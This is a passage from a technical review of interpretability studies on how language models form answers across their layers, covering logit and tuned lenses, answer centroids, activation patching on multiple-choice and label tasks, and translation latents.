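A low $H$ means that a few directions account for nearly all of the matrix. This happens in the middle layers because the state at the first token becomes enormous, growing by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Suppose it has a length of 1,000 and the states at 100 other positions each have a length of 1. The first direction then accounts for at least

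$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}100}\approx 99.99\%$$

of the total, however much the other 100 states differ from one another. So a low $H$ is not evidence that the state at the answer position has narrowed to "a corner square". In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the first token's state from growing, and $H$ stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

Compression may not be necessary for the middle stage. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that run the same block of layers several times. It found no consistent compression, but many of the models still went through stages like those of ordinary models and repeated them in every loop.

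Another result from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues is more relevant to the hypothesis. On question-answering benchmarks with fixed options, the logit lens's accuracy in the larger models stayed roughly flat until depth 0.4 to 0.6 and then rose sharply. Linear probes on the same benchmarks did best between depths 0.25 and 0.75 and then got worse. We would expect this pattern if the content comes first and the tokens later. However, differences between the two methods could explain some or all of the gap between the curves, since a trained probe can compute answers itself and the logit lens can miss them.

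### What the second half of the layers adds

Csordás and colleagues tested whether early and late layers differ in function. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but it affected the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did.

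They then skipped layers only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model made almost no difference, except for a few at the very top. The logit lens began to converge on the final prediction at about the depth where this effect faded. Late layers therefore seem to work mainly on the token the model is about to produce, as the hypothesis requires.

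Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model refines a probability distribution. As with sharpening, this could mean choosing between "9" and "nine" or between "9" and "3". The weak dependence among late layers makes a long chain of formatting steps unlikely. If one layer turned the chosen square into a number and another turned the number into a digit, the second would need the result of the first. The late layers seem instead to contribute separately to the prediction of the next token, though each could still convert part of the content that was ready at mid-depth.

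In another experiment, they tested how far into Llama 3.1 8B the answer still depends on the states of the prompt tokens. They replaced one token's state after a given layer with an average state, which contains nothing specific to that token. In a simple arithmetic problem, this affected the answer up to about the middle of the model and hardly at all after that. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, but replacements in the second half again had little effect. This suggests that by mid-depth, the later positions had already received the necessary information from the earlier ones. That information could have been the answer itself or just the numbers from which to compute it.

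Csordás and colleagues found that models didn't shift to deeper layers as maths problems got harder or factual questions needed more steps, using 20 examples at each level. Such a shift would have been further evidence that an answer settles when the computation is finished. They measured how strongly each layer influenced later tokens, not when the answer became readable, so the answer could still appear later for hard questions. But their result does suggest that these models spread their computation across layers in much the same way whatever the difficulty.

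### Frequent words as early guesses

The tuned lens shows the early layers in more detail. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta and colleagues cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and recorded the lens's top token at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In Pythia-6.9B, the corpus's ten most common tokens made up over 75 percent of the top guesses after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. When the first-layer guess was one of these ten, the final prediction was different about 80 percent of the time. First-layer guesses from outside the thousand most common tokens almost never became the final prediction.

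Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing and then refining. The logit lens shows nearly the opposite in early layers, where its top guesses are mostly rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's known unreliability in those layers. To check whether the tuned lens simply learns common tokens best, they retrained it with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent guess in early layers.

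That check makes a training artefact less likely, but it leaves open whether the guess belongs to the model or to the lens. Suppose an early state contains no information about the text. The distribution $q$ that then minimises the lens's average KL divergence is just the model's average output,

$$q=\mathbb{E}[p]$$

and the top token of that distribution is naturally a very common one. The lens could produce it from its constant $b_\ell$ alone. Gupta and colleagues give essentially the same reason for the guesses, namely that early layers haven't yet gathered enough context to do better than word frequencies. A common word at the top may therefore mean only that the state has little to offer.

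A frequency guess is not a coarse answer in the sense that claim 2 needs. A coarse answer such as "a corner square" depends on the board and narrows the options, since it is true of square 9 and false of square 6. The frequency guess "the" is a complete answer that is usually wrong, and it doesn't narrow the options. When the model later replaces "the" with "diagonal", it is changing its answer rather than adding detail to it.

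The early guesses do depend somewhat on the text, though. About one in five of the common ones survives to the end. A guess that ignored the text could match that rate only if a single token made up a fifth of all final predictions, which is unlikely when the top ten tokens together make up a third. Even the first layer receives the current token, and "to" is a good guess after "according".

### Word classes and answers of several tokens

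Gupta and colleagues also measured the layer at which the final prediction first reaches the top of the tuned lens's ranking. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached the top at around layer 5 on average (depth 0.16). Nouns, verbs and adjectives did not reach it until nearly layer 20 (0.63).

The averages compare different predictions, so they don't show whether the model settles grammar before meaning within a single prediction. After "Today is a sunny", for example, the model predicts "day", and "day" appears late. On the form-first account, the model would have settled on a noun at some earlier layer, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

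A lens that shows "the" by default could also produce this gap. Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurement using the layer where a token last enters the top ranks, and found similar results. But a default guess that later layers never replace would pass this test too. A fairer comparison would also count how often the lens shows "the" at layer 5 when the model ends up predicting something else. This probably happens often, since many first-layer guesses change.

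The pattern is different for factual prompts. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" to compare answers of one, two and three tokens, counting only correct answers. One-token answers became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. The first token of a longer answer became top-ranked only at about layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens appeared at about layers 27, 20 and 12, which are 0.84, 0.63 and 0.38 of the way through the model.

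The model predicts "City" on a separate pass, when its input already contains most of the answer, "New York", so the early appearance of this third token isn't evidence that the model settles content early. The late appearance of the first token, "New", is more interesting, but a lens that prints only tokens can't show whether the model recalled New York City late or had it by mid-depth and took until a depth of 0.84 to turn it into "New".

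Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token is harder because the model has to anticipate the rest of the name. Another possible reason is that answers of several tokens are often rarer names, since tokenisers tend to give common words a single token. The pattern weakened for wrong answers, where the first token of a longer answer no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer.

### Answer centroids

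To look for the content without going through the vocabulary, Rana, in *The Shape of Wisdom*, compared states with one another. The study used 2,256 facts with 62 recurring answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" is one of the questions. Because the answers recur, many questions about different people, towns and films should lead to "Argentina", and their states can be averaged:

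$$c_a=\frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q\in Q_a}h_q$$

Here $Q_a$ is the set of questions to which the model gave answer $a$, right or wrong, and $h_q$ is the state at the answer position after a given layer. The average $c_a$ is the answer's centroid at that layer. Rana used the questions on half of the subjects to build the centroids and the rest to test them. For each test question, Rana rescaled the states so that a few very large coordinates wouldn't dominate the distance, then found the nearest centroid among answers of the same kind, such as the 24 countries. Readability is the share of test questions for which the nearest centroid belongs to the answer the model gave.

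Readability jumped within a single layer in all four models. The onset layer here is the first layer where readability reaches the midpoint between chance and its peak.

| Model | Layers | Onset layer (depth) | Readability one layer earlier | Readability at onset | Peak readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 (0.47) | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 (0.71) | 28% | 67% | 92% |
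| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 (0.62) | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 (0.62) | 35% | 74% | 86% |

When Rana shuffled the answers among the questions, readability was only 6 to 8 percent. A method that used only the spelling of the question, which can suggest, for example, that a name is Japanese, reached 11 to 18 percent.

Some of the abruptness comes from the measure, because a state that moves steadily towards its centroid changes its nearest neighbour all at once. Rana therefore also measured how tightly the states cluster around their centroids relative to the distance between centroids. This tightness rose 16- to 25-fold over the whole model. An unusually large part of the rise came around the onset, but the rise continued for about ten more layers. Still, readability would rise gradually if each question crossed over at its own depth. The shared jump fits the fixed schedule that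 Csordás and colleagues found. In Llama 3.1 8B, it also comes at about the depth where the model no longer needed the earlier tokens in their examples.

This is better evidence for claim 1 than any of the results on ordinary text. It supports "by mid-depth" in Llama-3.1-8B, but an onset at 0.71 in Qwen2.5-7B is hard to call early-to-middle. The jump was also much smaller for sports (7 to 19 percentage points) than for the other kinds of answer (41 to 52). Sports are the only answers in the set that aren't names, but there are at most ten of them, all from one type of question, so the reason for the smaller jump isn't clear.

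The study offers little support for a coarse stage. Before the jump, readability was already 20 to 55 percent, well above both controls, so the states contained something about the answer. It might have been a region, such as South America, which could be tested by checking whether the early mistakes are mostly neighbouring countries, such as Chile in place of Argentina. But if the model were narrowing the answer down, this early readability should have grown towards the jump, and it didn't. The measure also can't show whether "a country" comes before "Argentina", because it only compares countries with each other.

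Wrong answers suggest that the state holds a shortlist. Rana called an error a near miss if the model chose the right option when given the same question as multiple choice. For near misses, the right answer's centroid typically ranked first or second at the onset layer, compared with fourth to eighth for other errors. But the shortlist is readable at the same layer as the answer, not earlier.

The centroids don't depend much on the question. In Llama-3.1-8B at depth 0.9, centroids from one type of question, such as citizenship, identified the answers to other types 91 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the standard centroids. Centroids from plainly worded questions did just as well on casual rewordings. When two models gave different answers to the same question, each model's state at its onset layer was closer to the centroid of its own answer in 66 to 88 percent of cases.

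### Moving a state to another answer

To test whether the model uses this information, Rana took questions that a model had answered wrongly and shifted the state at one layer from the centroid of the given answer to that of the right one:

$$h'=h+(c_{\mathrm{right}}-c_{\mathrm{given}})$$

At depth 0.9, the shift towards the correct centroid fixed 97 percent of the wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 94 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 83 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. Random shifts of the same length changed many replies but produced the right answer in only 2 to 4 percent of cases. Before the onset, the shift towards the correct centroid fixed 0 to 1 percent of the wrong answers.

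The 83 to 97 percent figures are not the study's strongest evidence, though they are its most striking. Centroids move apart with depth, so the shift grows from 3–5 percent of the state's length at depth 0.2 to 42–49 percent at depth 0.9. Like any late patch, a change that large just before the output could work even if the model had made no use of the centroids at any earlier layer.

The contrast at the onset is harder to explain in this way. Rana compared shifts of similar size on both sides of it. At the last depth tested before the onset, a full shift of 5 to 8 percent of the state's length corrected 0 to 1 percent of wrong answers. At the first depth tested at or after the onset, a half shift of 6 to 8 percent corrected 4 to 16 percent. In Llama-3.2-1B, Rana also enlarged the early shifts:

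| Layer in Llama-3.2-1B | Shift, as a share of the state's length | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the onset (layers 3, 6 and 8) | 17% | at most 2% |
| Before the onset (layers 3, 6 and 8) | 44% | at most 4% |
| At the onset (layer 10) | 17% | 36% |

The 36 percent at layer 10 is better evidence for claim 4 than the 83 percent at depth 0.9, because layer 10 is further from the output. The size of the shift alone can't explain the difference, because the larger early shift did no better than a random one.

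An early shift may fail because the answer hasn't reached the answer position yet. Rana suggests, but has not tested, that attention brings the answer there at the onset and overwrites anything the experimenter added earlier. If so, the model may have recalled "Argentina" several layers earlier at the position of the person's name, and the onset would mark when the answer arrived rather than when the model settled it.

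The signal that appears at the onset could represent the country or a plan to write its name. Rana removed the unembedding directions of all the tokens in the 62 answer names from every state, and readability in Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 94 percent. So the centroid isn't just the final output direction of "Argentina". But a plan to say "Argentina" could be encoded differently at mid-depth, like the digit in the two-coordinate example, and Rana acknowledges that the tests can't distinguish such a plan from the answer itself.

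The transfer between wordings can't separate the answer from its format, because it varies only the question. In the notation $t=g(c,s)$, the required form $s$ was always the plain English name, so each country always had the same output word. The comparison with token-based lenses doesn't settle the matter either. Single-token facts reached the top of the tuned lens at about layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, while Rana's onset in Llama-3.1-8B was at layer 15. Five layers of formatting would explain the difference, but so would the lens's harder test, which ranks the answer against the whole vocabulary, whereas a centroid is compared with only 23 other countries. The two studies also used different questions and slightly different models. A better test would ask for the same country as "Argentina", as "AR" or as the letter of an option. Rana did ask multiple-choice versions of the questions, but used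 them only to sort the errors.

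## Multiple choice and fixed labels: the choice and the letter that reports it

In a multiple-choice question, an experimenter can change how the model has to write its answer without changing the answer itself. Suppose the prompt says that corn is yellow, asks for the colour of corn and lists four options: A. yellow, B. grey, C. blue, D. pink. The required output is "A". If yellow moves to second place, the output becomes "B". If the order stays the same but the labels are Q, Z, R and X, the output becomes "Q". The model has to find the colour's place in the list and then the label for that place, and the experimenter can vary the order and the labels separately.

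A model can give the right answer as a word but fail to pick the letter that labels it. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used questions whose answer is a colour to test versions of Olmo, an open model, from different points in training. Every version was right every time when it could write the colour as a word. When the choice was between two labelled options, an early version answered "B" in 99.5 percent of cases, while a later version got 99 percent right.

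### How the choice reaches the answer position

Wiegreffe and colleagues published two rounds of experiments. The first used two answer options and the models Olmo-7B-SFT and Llama 2 13B Chat. The second used four options and three newer models: Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Olmo 0724 7B Instruct. They picked these models because the models stayed accurate when the correct option changed position or the labels changed. Besides the colour task, they used HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. Most prompts began with three solved examples.

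The main patching experiment used questions that a model answered correctly with the options in two different orders, and patched the state at the answer position from one run into the other. In Olmo 0724, patches before layer 22 had no visible effect, and from layer 24 of 32 (depth 0.75) the model gave the letter from the run that supplied the state. In the older Olmo, the switch came at layer 21 (0.66). In Llama 2 13B Chat, it was spread over layers 15 to 21 of 40 (0.38 to 0.53). Both Olmo models switched at the same layer on the easy colour task and on HellaSwag. The attention block caused the switch, and in Olmo 0724 most of the effect came from one attention head.

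Yellow is the right answer in both runs, so if the patched state carried only "yellow", the remaining layers would match it to the list in the prompt and output the same letter as without the patch. The output changed, so the state carried either the answer's position in the list or its letter.

A second patch helps to separate these two. Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the correct option in the same position and changed the labels from letters to numbers. When they pasted states from the numbered prompt into the lettered one, Olmo 0724 started to output the number only at layer 29 (0.91). They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the correct option and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position. If so, the state represents "the first option" for about five layers before it represents "A" or "1".

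This is better evidence for a late formatting step than any from the experiments on factual questions, because only the label differs between the two prompts. The kind of patch that succeeded at layer 29 failed at layers 24 to 28, where a patch from a reordered list succeeded. That contrast is more informative than the success at layer 29, since late patches nearly always work. But a depth of 0.75 is rather late for a choice that the hypothesis places in the early-to-middle layers.

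The logit lens shows what happens after the choice arrives. In Olmo 0724, only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer had a noticeable effect on the scores of the four letters. The attention blocks in layers 26, 27 and 29 raised the winning letter above the others, while the feed-forward blocks raised all four about equally. In the older Olmo, Wiegreffe and colleagues found 13 heads and feed-forward blocks that favoured one letter over the other:

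- three always favoured "A", though less strongly when the model was going to answer "B";
- four always favoured "B", with the same reservation;
- three favoured whichever letter the model was going to output;
- three were active only when it was going to output "B".

More than half of these components push towards a fixed letter regardless of the question, so the late layers do more than convert a finished choice into a letter.

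The first round also compared letter answers with word answers. When the model had to write the colour, the logit lens gave noticeable probability to a token by layer 22 in Olmo and layer 18 in Llama 2. When it had to write a letter, the letters became noticeably probable at layer 23 in both models, and the right one wasn't clearly more probable than the others until about layer 30 in Olmo and 32 in Llama 2. The model may use the extra layers to turn a colour into a letter, but the lettered task also requires it to find the colour in a list, which is more work than a change of format.

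### Unusual labels

When the answer labels were Q, Z, R and X, the logit lens first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D in Olmo 0724 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, although the prompt contained none of these labels. It then switched abruptly to the required letters, at layer 29 of 32 in Olmo (0.91 of the model's depth) and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen (0.82). Another random set, O, E, B and P, gave a similar result. The older Olmo favoured A and B until layer 30 (0.94) even when the two labels were C and D.

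This detour isn't a general stage of multiple-choice answering, because it depends on the model and the labels. Llama 2 13B Chat raised "C" and "D" straight away, and among the newer models, Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the detour only for Olmo and Qwen, not for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Even in Olmo, the letters A to D stayed negligible when the labels were 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The lens may show "A" because Olmo's state represents the first option, not the letter. "A" usually labels the first item in a list, so the direction for "the first option" may resemble the direction for "A", and a lens that prints only tokens would then show "A". If so, Olmo holds the position of its choice until layer 29 and then looks up the label "Q", rather than first answering "A" and translating it into "Q". The experiment with numbers suggests this explanation.

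Alternatively, "A" to "D" may be default guesses that carry no information about the answer, like the common words that the tuned lens shows in early layers. In that case, the same letter should lead on every question. If the letters instead stand for positions, "A" should lead when Q is right and "B" when Z is right.

### A choice made before the answer position

Both rounds of patching changed only the answer position. But the model reads the options earlier and could choose among them before the end of the prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the choice at those earlier positions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used 2,365 school science questions and a version of the colour task with "this object" in place of a real object's name, so that the model couldn't answer from memory.

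They first trained a linear probe, using only science questions, to predict from the activations at the line break after each option whether the model would choose that option. Applied unchanged to the colour task, the probe picked out the right option every time from layer 12 in Llama (0.43) and layer 20 in Qwen (0.56) until near the top of each model. Science questions and colour copying share little beyond the multiple-choice layout, so the probe evidently detects a fairly general signal that an option is right.

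A second probe predicted which of the four options the model would choose. Wong and colleagues trained one version on the line break after the last option and others on the tokens that introduce the answer ("Answer", the colon and an opening bracket). The choice became readable in intermediate layers at the line break, but at the answer tokens it stayed hard to read until late layers, where it quickly became much easier to read.

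With the usual labels, though, "the first option" and "A" always go together, so these probes could have learned either. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the labels without moving the options and without retraining the probes. They scored each probe twice, once on the position of the right option and once on its new label:

| Where the probe reads | Score on the position | Score on the new label |
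|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | high in middle layers | collapses in all layers |
| Tokens just before the answer | collapses near the output | rises late, close to perfect |

This is the most direct separation of content from surface form so far. It supports the claim that the model picks an option by mid-depth and finds the label late. But the early choice occurs earlier in the text than the answer position, where claim 1 places it. Together with the Olmo patches, this suggests that the model marks the winning option while reading the list, attention brings that option's position to the end of the prompt at around depth 0.7, and the state represents the label a few layers later. No one has traced all three steps in a single model, so this order is plausible but not established.

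The patching results of Wong and colleagues are harder to interpret. They changed only the part of the state that the four-way probe reads. Changing it at the line break after the last option had almost no effect on the output, but changing it at the opening bracket just before the answer had a large effect. They conclude that the early signal doesn't control the answer by itself. The early signal may also be one of several copies. If the answer position reads the marks beside the individual options, changing the summary at the end of the list would leave those marks in place.

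A different patch in the same study fits this second explanation. Suppose the first prompt lists "(A) white" and "(B) grey", the second lists "(A) grey" and "(B) white", and white is right in both. Wong and colleagues copied the mark for "right option" from the line breaks in the first prompt to those in the second. There were two ways to match the options:

1. By label, the strong mark after "(A) white" goes to "(A) grey" and the weak one after "(B) grey" goes to "(B) white". This restored 75 percent of the original preference for "A" in Llama and 38 percent in Qwen.
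2. By content, the strong mark goes from white to white. This restored nothing in either model, and in Llama it moved the preference slightly the wrong way.

Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the mark is tied to the label. A simpler account is that the mark only means "right option". White already has a strong mark in the second prompt, so copying another mark there should change little, while moving the mark to grey should make the model choose grey. If so, the result is causal evidence that the model uses a judgement about content formed before the answer position.

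Marking the correct option on its final tokens can't be the whole mechanism. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that some prompts make such a mark impossible, and that an analysis of individual heads points to a similar mechanism whether or not the mark is possible. For example, if the question comes after the list, the states at the options can't contain its answer, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The model must then compare the options with the question later, perhaps at the answer position.

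### Which labels are eligible

In other evidence, models seem to settle the form of the answer first. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* studied four tasks that each have a fixed set of answers: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), sentiment in film reviews (SST), whether one sentence follows from another (NLI), and whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC). Each prompt contained four solved examples. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to record the average rank of every permitted answer at each layer, mainly in Pythia-6.9B.

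The permitted answers usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the model. On MMLU, "A", "B", "C" and "D" rose together above the rest of the vocabulary. In the second half, their order kept changing before one settled in first place. Gupta and colleagues call the first phase option collection and the second option reasoning. They place the transition at the first layer where the permitted answers fill all the top ranks, which means the top four on MMLU and the top two on SST, where the answers are "positive" and "negative".

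To check the two phases without a lens, they patched the state at the answer position from a film-review prompt into an MMLU prompt, one layer at a time, and measured how often the output was one of the four letters, one of the two sentiment words, or something else. The model still answered with a letter after an early patch, but it answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative" after a patch beyond the transition. This switch occurred at about the same depth as the transition found with the tuned lens.

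The early part of the curves shows that the remaining layers can still read the MMLU prompt and produce an eligible answer, but not whether that answer is right, because any of the four letters counts. The late part would look the same whether the patched state held both sentiment words or had settled on one. A patch that merely damaged the computation would produce other tokens, so the third curve rules out that explanation where it stays low.

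A better count would compare each patched answer with the film review that the patch came from. Suppose a patch just after the transition comes from a negative review. If the model had already classified the review, the output should be "negative". If it had only collected the two label words, the remaining layers would have to choose between them with an exam question in the prompt, and the choice should be close to a guess or a default.

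### Whether the two accounts conflict

For ordinary labels, the accounts largely agree. Gupta and colleagues measured when a set of symbols becomes eligible, while Wiegreffe and colleagues measured when one symbol beats the others. A model could rank the four letters at the top by depth 0.5, receive the position of the winning option at 0.7, and then raise that option's letter above the others. Ranks can also reveal letters that a plot of probabilities would hardly show, because four letters can hold the top four ranks with a probability of 1 percent each.

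The accounts differ on unusual labels. When the prompt requires Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 0724 still favors A to D in its mid-to-late layers. It switches to the required letters only at layer 29, probably after information about the position of the chosen option has arrived. Whether form or content comes first may therefore depend on how familiar the form is. The model can promote A to D long before it has an answer, whereas it settles on random letters last. Even with familiar labels, Olmo's feed-forward blocks were still promoting all four letters at layer 29, so this process isn't confined to early layers.

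The evidence that the choice comes late is weaker than the evidence that the options come early, because of how Gupta and colleagues averaged. Suppose that at some layer the model ranks the right letter first on every question and the other three in random order behind it, and that each letter is right on a quarter of the questions. The average rank of "A" over all questions is then

$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac34\cdot\frac{2+3+4}{3}=2.5$$

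and the same holds for "B", "C" and "D". If the model had made no choice and ranked the four letters at random, each would also average 2.5. An average over all questions therefore can't distinguish a perfect choice from none. Averages over the questions where "A" is right, compared with those where "B" is right, would.

Label bias can also hide when a model reaches its judgment. In Pythia-6.9B, "A" tended to rank highest in the middle layers on MMLU, and on average "positive" led on the film reviews until the last layer. The model may still have judged the reviews earlier. Suppose "positive" starts 2 points ahead of "negative", and by mid-depth a good review adds 1 point to its lead and a bad review subtracts 1. "Positive" then leads by 3 points after good reviews and by 1 after bad ones, so it ranks first every time, even though the size of its lead perfectly separates good reviews from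 bad.

Such biases can persist in the output. The base version of the older Olmo, which Wiegreffe and colleagues excluded from their main analysis, got 85 percent of two-option HellaSwag questions right when the correct answer was "A" and 22 percent when it was "B".

### Correct labels that late layers overturn

In the experiments so far, the late layers could in principle do nothing more than find the right symbol. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, created a situation in which those layers make the answer worse. They gave models up to 40 solved examples with systematically wrong labels, such as "Negative" after every favourable film review and "Positive" after every unfavourable one, and then asked the models to label a new text. They tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets and read every layer with the logit lens.

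Their accuracy measure corrects for label bias. With two labels, an answer counts as right if the correct label has a higher probability than its median probability over the dataset. In the example above, a lead of 1 point for "positive" would count as an answer of "negative", because it falls below the typical lead of 2.

In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples had right or wrong labels. The two accuracies then diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers, which were nearly the same across datasets. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), the gap reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14, about halfway through the model, on all but two datasets. The divergence came at layers 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and at layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B. After that, accuracy generally kept rising with right labels and fell with wrong ones.

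Stopping early therefore helped. To find out which part of the late layers did the damage, Halawi and colleagues removed either the attention heads or the feed-forward blocks after layer 16 of GPT-J (0.57):

| GPT-J after layer 16 | Accuracy, wrong examples | Accuracy, correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 37% | 66% |
| Attention heads removed | 48% | 64% |
| Feed-forward blocks removed | 38% | 66% |
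| Both removed | 48% | 64% |

Removing both gave a much smaller benefit in the other two models tested this way, about 3 points in GPT-2 XL and 1 point in GPT-NeoX-20B.

Some late attention heads copy wrong labels by attending to earlier examples of the same class as the new text and raising the score of the label that follows them. Halawi and colleagues used a toy task to find the five GPT-J heads that did this most strongly, which raised the wrong label by an average of 6.5 points more than the right one. Removing these five heads, about 1 percent of the total, closed 39 percent of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and wrong examples across the 14 datasets, while removing five random heads barely helped.

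This result may be consistent with claim 3, even though the late layers turn a right answer into a wrong one, as they also do with some correct moves in chess, because consistently swapped labels are also a code. If the prompt always uses "Negative" for favourable reviews, a model that writes "Negative" after one may have kept the content and followed the prompt's naming. The late layers would then have changed $s$ but not $c$ in $t=g(c,s)$.

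Swapped labels alone can't show whether the late layers lose correct content or relabel it, but Halawi and colleagues also tested random labels, which give the model no consistent relabelling to follow. Random labels still lowered GPT-J's final accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with correct labels, while swapped labels lowered it by 28. Stopping early also did better than running the whole model with random labels. At least part of the late change is therefore a loss of correct content, though the rest could be relabelling.

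Halawi and colleagues reject the idea that relabelling explains everything, for a different reason. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" in the film-review examples with "A" and "B". Stopping early gave better than chance accuracy with the ordinary words, even when the examples were wrong, but not with the letters. The meaning of the label words evidently matters in the middle layers, but this doesn't show what the late layers do with them. The middle layers may represent the sentiment in both cases, and the logit lens may show it only when the label is a word for that sentiment. "A" gets its meaning from the examples in the prompt, so a model that represents the review as favourable still has to find the matching letter. A linear probe trained to read sentiment from the lettered prompts could test whether the sentiment is represented before the lens can show it.

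## Translation: one meaning in several languages and scripts

To translate a word, a model has to keep its meaning and change how it is written. Translation is therefore a natural test of claim 3, which is that the late layers do this. It also has an advantage over multiple choice because "flower" and "fleur" have the same meaning in any prompt, while the letter "A" has meaning only within its list. Researchers can therefore use a lens to look for that shared meaning in a language the prompt never asked for.

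### From "fleur" to "花"

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses translation prompts to test Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English makes up 89.7 percent of these models' training text and Chinese only 0.13 percent. A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and stops where its translation, "花", should begin.

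"Do Llamas Work in English?" applies the logit lens at every layer, at the position where the model predicts the answer. It avoids the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output and so could show "花" at a layer that still represented "flower".

A tokeniser can cut the same word in several ways, so they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it. With $q_\ell$ for the lens's distribution after layer $\ell$ and $w$ for the correct word in a given language,

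$$P_\ell(\text{language})=\sum_{t\,\in\,\mathrm{Start}(w)}q_\ell(t)$$

For the English word "flower", the sum covers the tokens "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", each with and without a leading space. This slightly overcounts, since "f" also begins "fish". The experiment excludes words whose translation begins with the same token as the English.

The largest model, with 80 layers, went through three phases:

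| Layers | Depth | Entropy of the lens's distribution | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | up to 0.5 | about 14 bits | neither |
| 41–70 | 0.5 to 0.88 | 1–2 bits | English ("flower") |
| 71–80 | 0.89 to 1 | low | Chinese ("花") |

The lens shows almost nothing in the first half of the layers, where the entropy is close to that of a uniform guess over the 32,000-token vocabulary, about 15 bits. The same sequence appeared in the smaller models and in Mistral-7B. It also appeared when the models had to write German, French or Russian, and when they had to fill a gap in a sentence, such as the name of the thing people use "to play sports like soccer and basketball".

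The one exception was a task that only required repeating a Chinese word, where the probability of the Chinese token rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenisation matters. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French words and 13 percent of the Russian. The detour through English seems to be shorter when a language has its own token for a word.

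### An English word or a shared concept

The lens result has two possible explanations. The model may translate "fleur" into English and then into Chinese, or its middle layers may hold a concept that belongs to no language but lies closer to the English token than to the Chinese one. Wendler and colleagues prefer the second explanation and attribute the closeness to the mostly English training text.

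A state with two coordinates shows how this could work. Let the first coordinate represent the language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and the second the concept of a flower. Suppose the unembedding row for "flower" is (−1, 1) and the row for "花" is (1, 0.5), so the English token responds more strongly to the concept. A state of (0, 4) favours no language. Its scores are nevertheless 4 for "flower" and 2 for "花", which gives the English word

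$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+e^2}\approx 0.88$$

or 88 percent of the probability that the two words share. If late layers add 3 to the language coordinate, the scores become 1 and 5, and "花" gets 98 percent. The concept coordinate stays at 4 throughout. But a state of (−3, 4), which does represent an English word, would also put "flower" on top, so the lens alone can't distinguish the two readings.

As further evidence, Wendler and colleagues measured how close the states come to the token vectors in general. They call this measure token energy:

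$$E(h)^2=\frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\|\hat{U}h\|^2/\|h\|^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\|\hat{U}\hat{U}^\top\|_F^2}$$

Here $\hat{U}$ is the unembedding with every row rescaled to length 1, and $v$ is the vocabulary size. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the state and the token vectors, and the denominator is the same average between pairs of token vectors. In the 70B model, the energy $E$ stayed around 20 percent until layer 70 and then rose to 30 percent, just as the lens output switched from English to Chinese. If the model had prepared the word "flower" the way it later prepares "花", $E$ should also have been high while the lens showed English. This is evidence against a finished English word in the middle layers, though the state could still contain one along with a lot of other information.

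Claim 3 could be true on both readings, since "flower" and "花" have the same content. The two readings differ on whether that content already has a surface form when it first becomes readable.

### Changing the language and the concept separately

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) replaced a model's internal states instead of only reading them. They ran Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, on pairs of translation prompts that differed in both the concept and the languages. For example, one prompt was for translating "book" from German into Italian, and the other was for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied states from the first prompt into the second and recorded which concept the model produced and in which language, across 200 such pairs.

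They did this at the answer position, where they replaced the state after a single layer, and at the last token of the word to be translated, where they replaced the state after one layer and all later ones.

| Position of the patch | Layer where it starts | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 0–11 | lemon, in Chinese |
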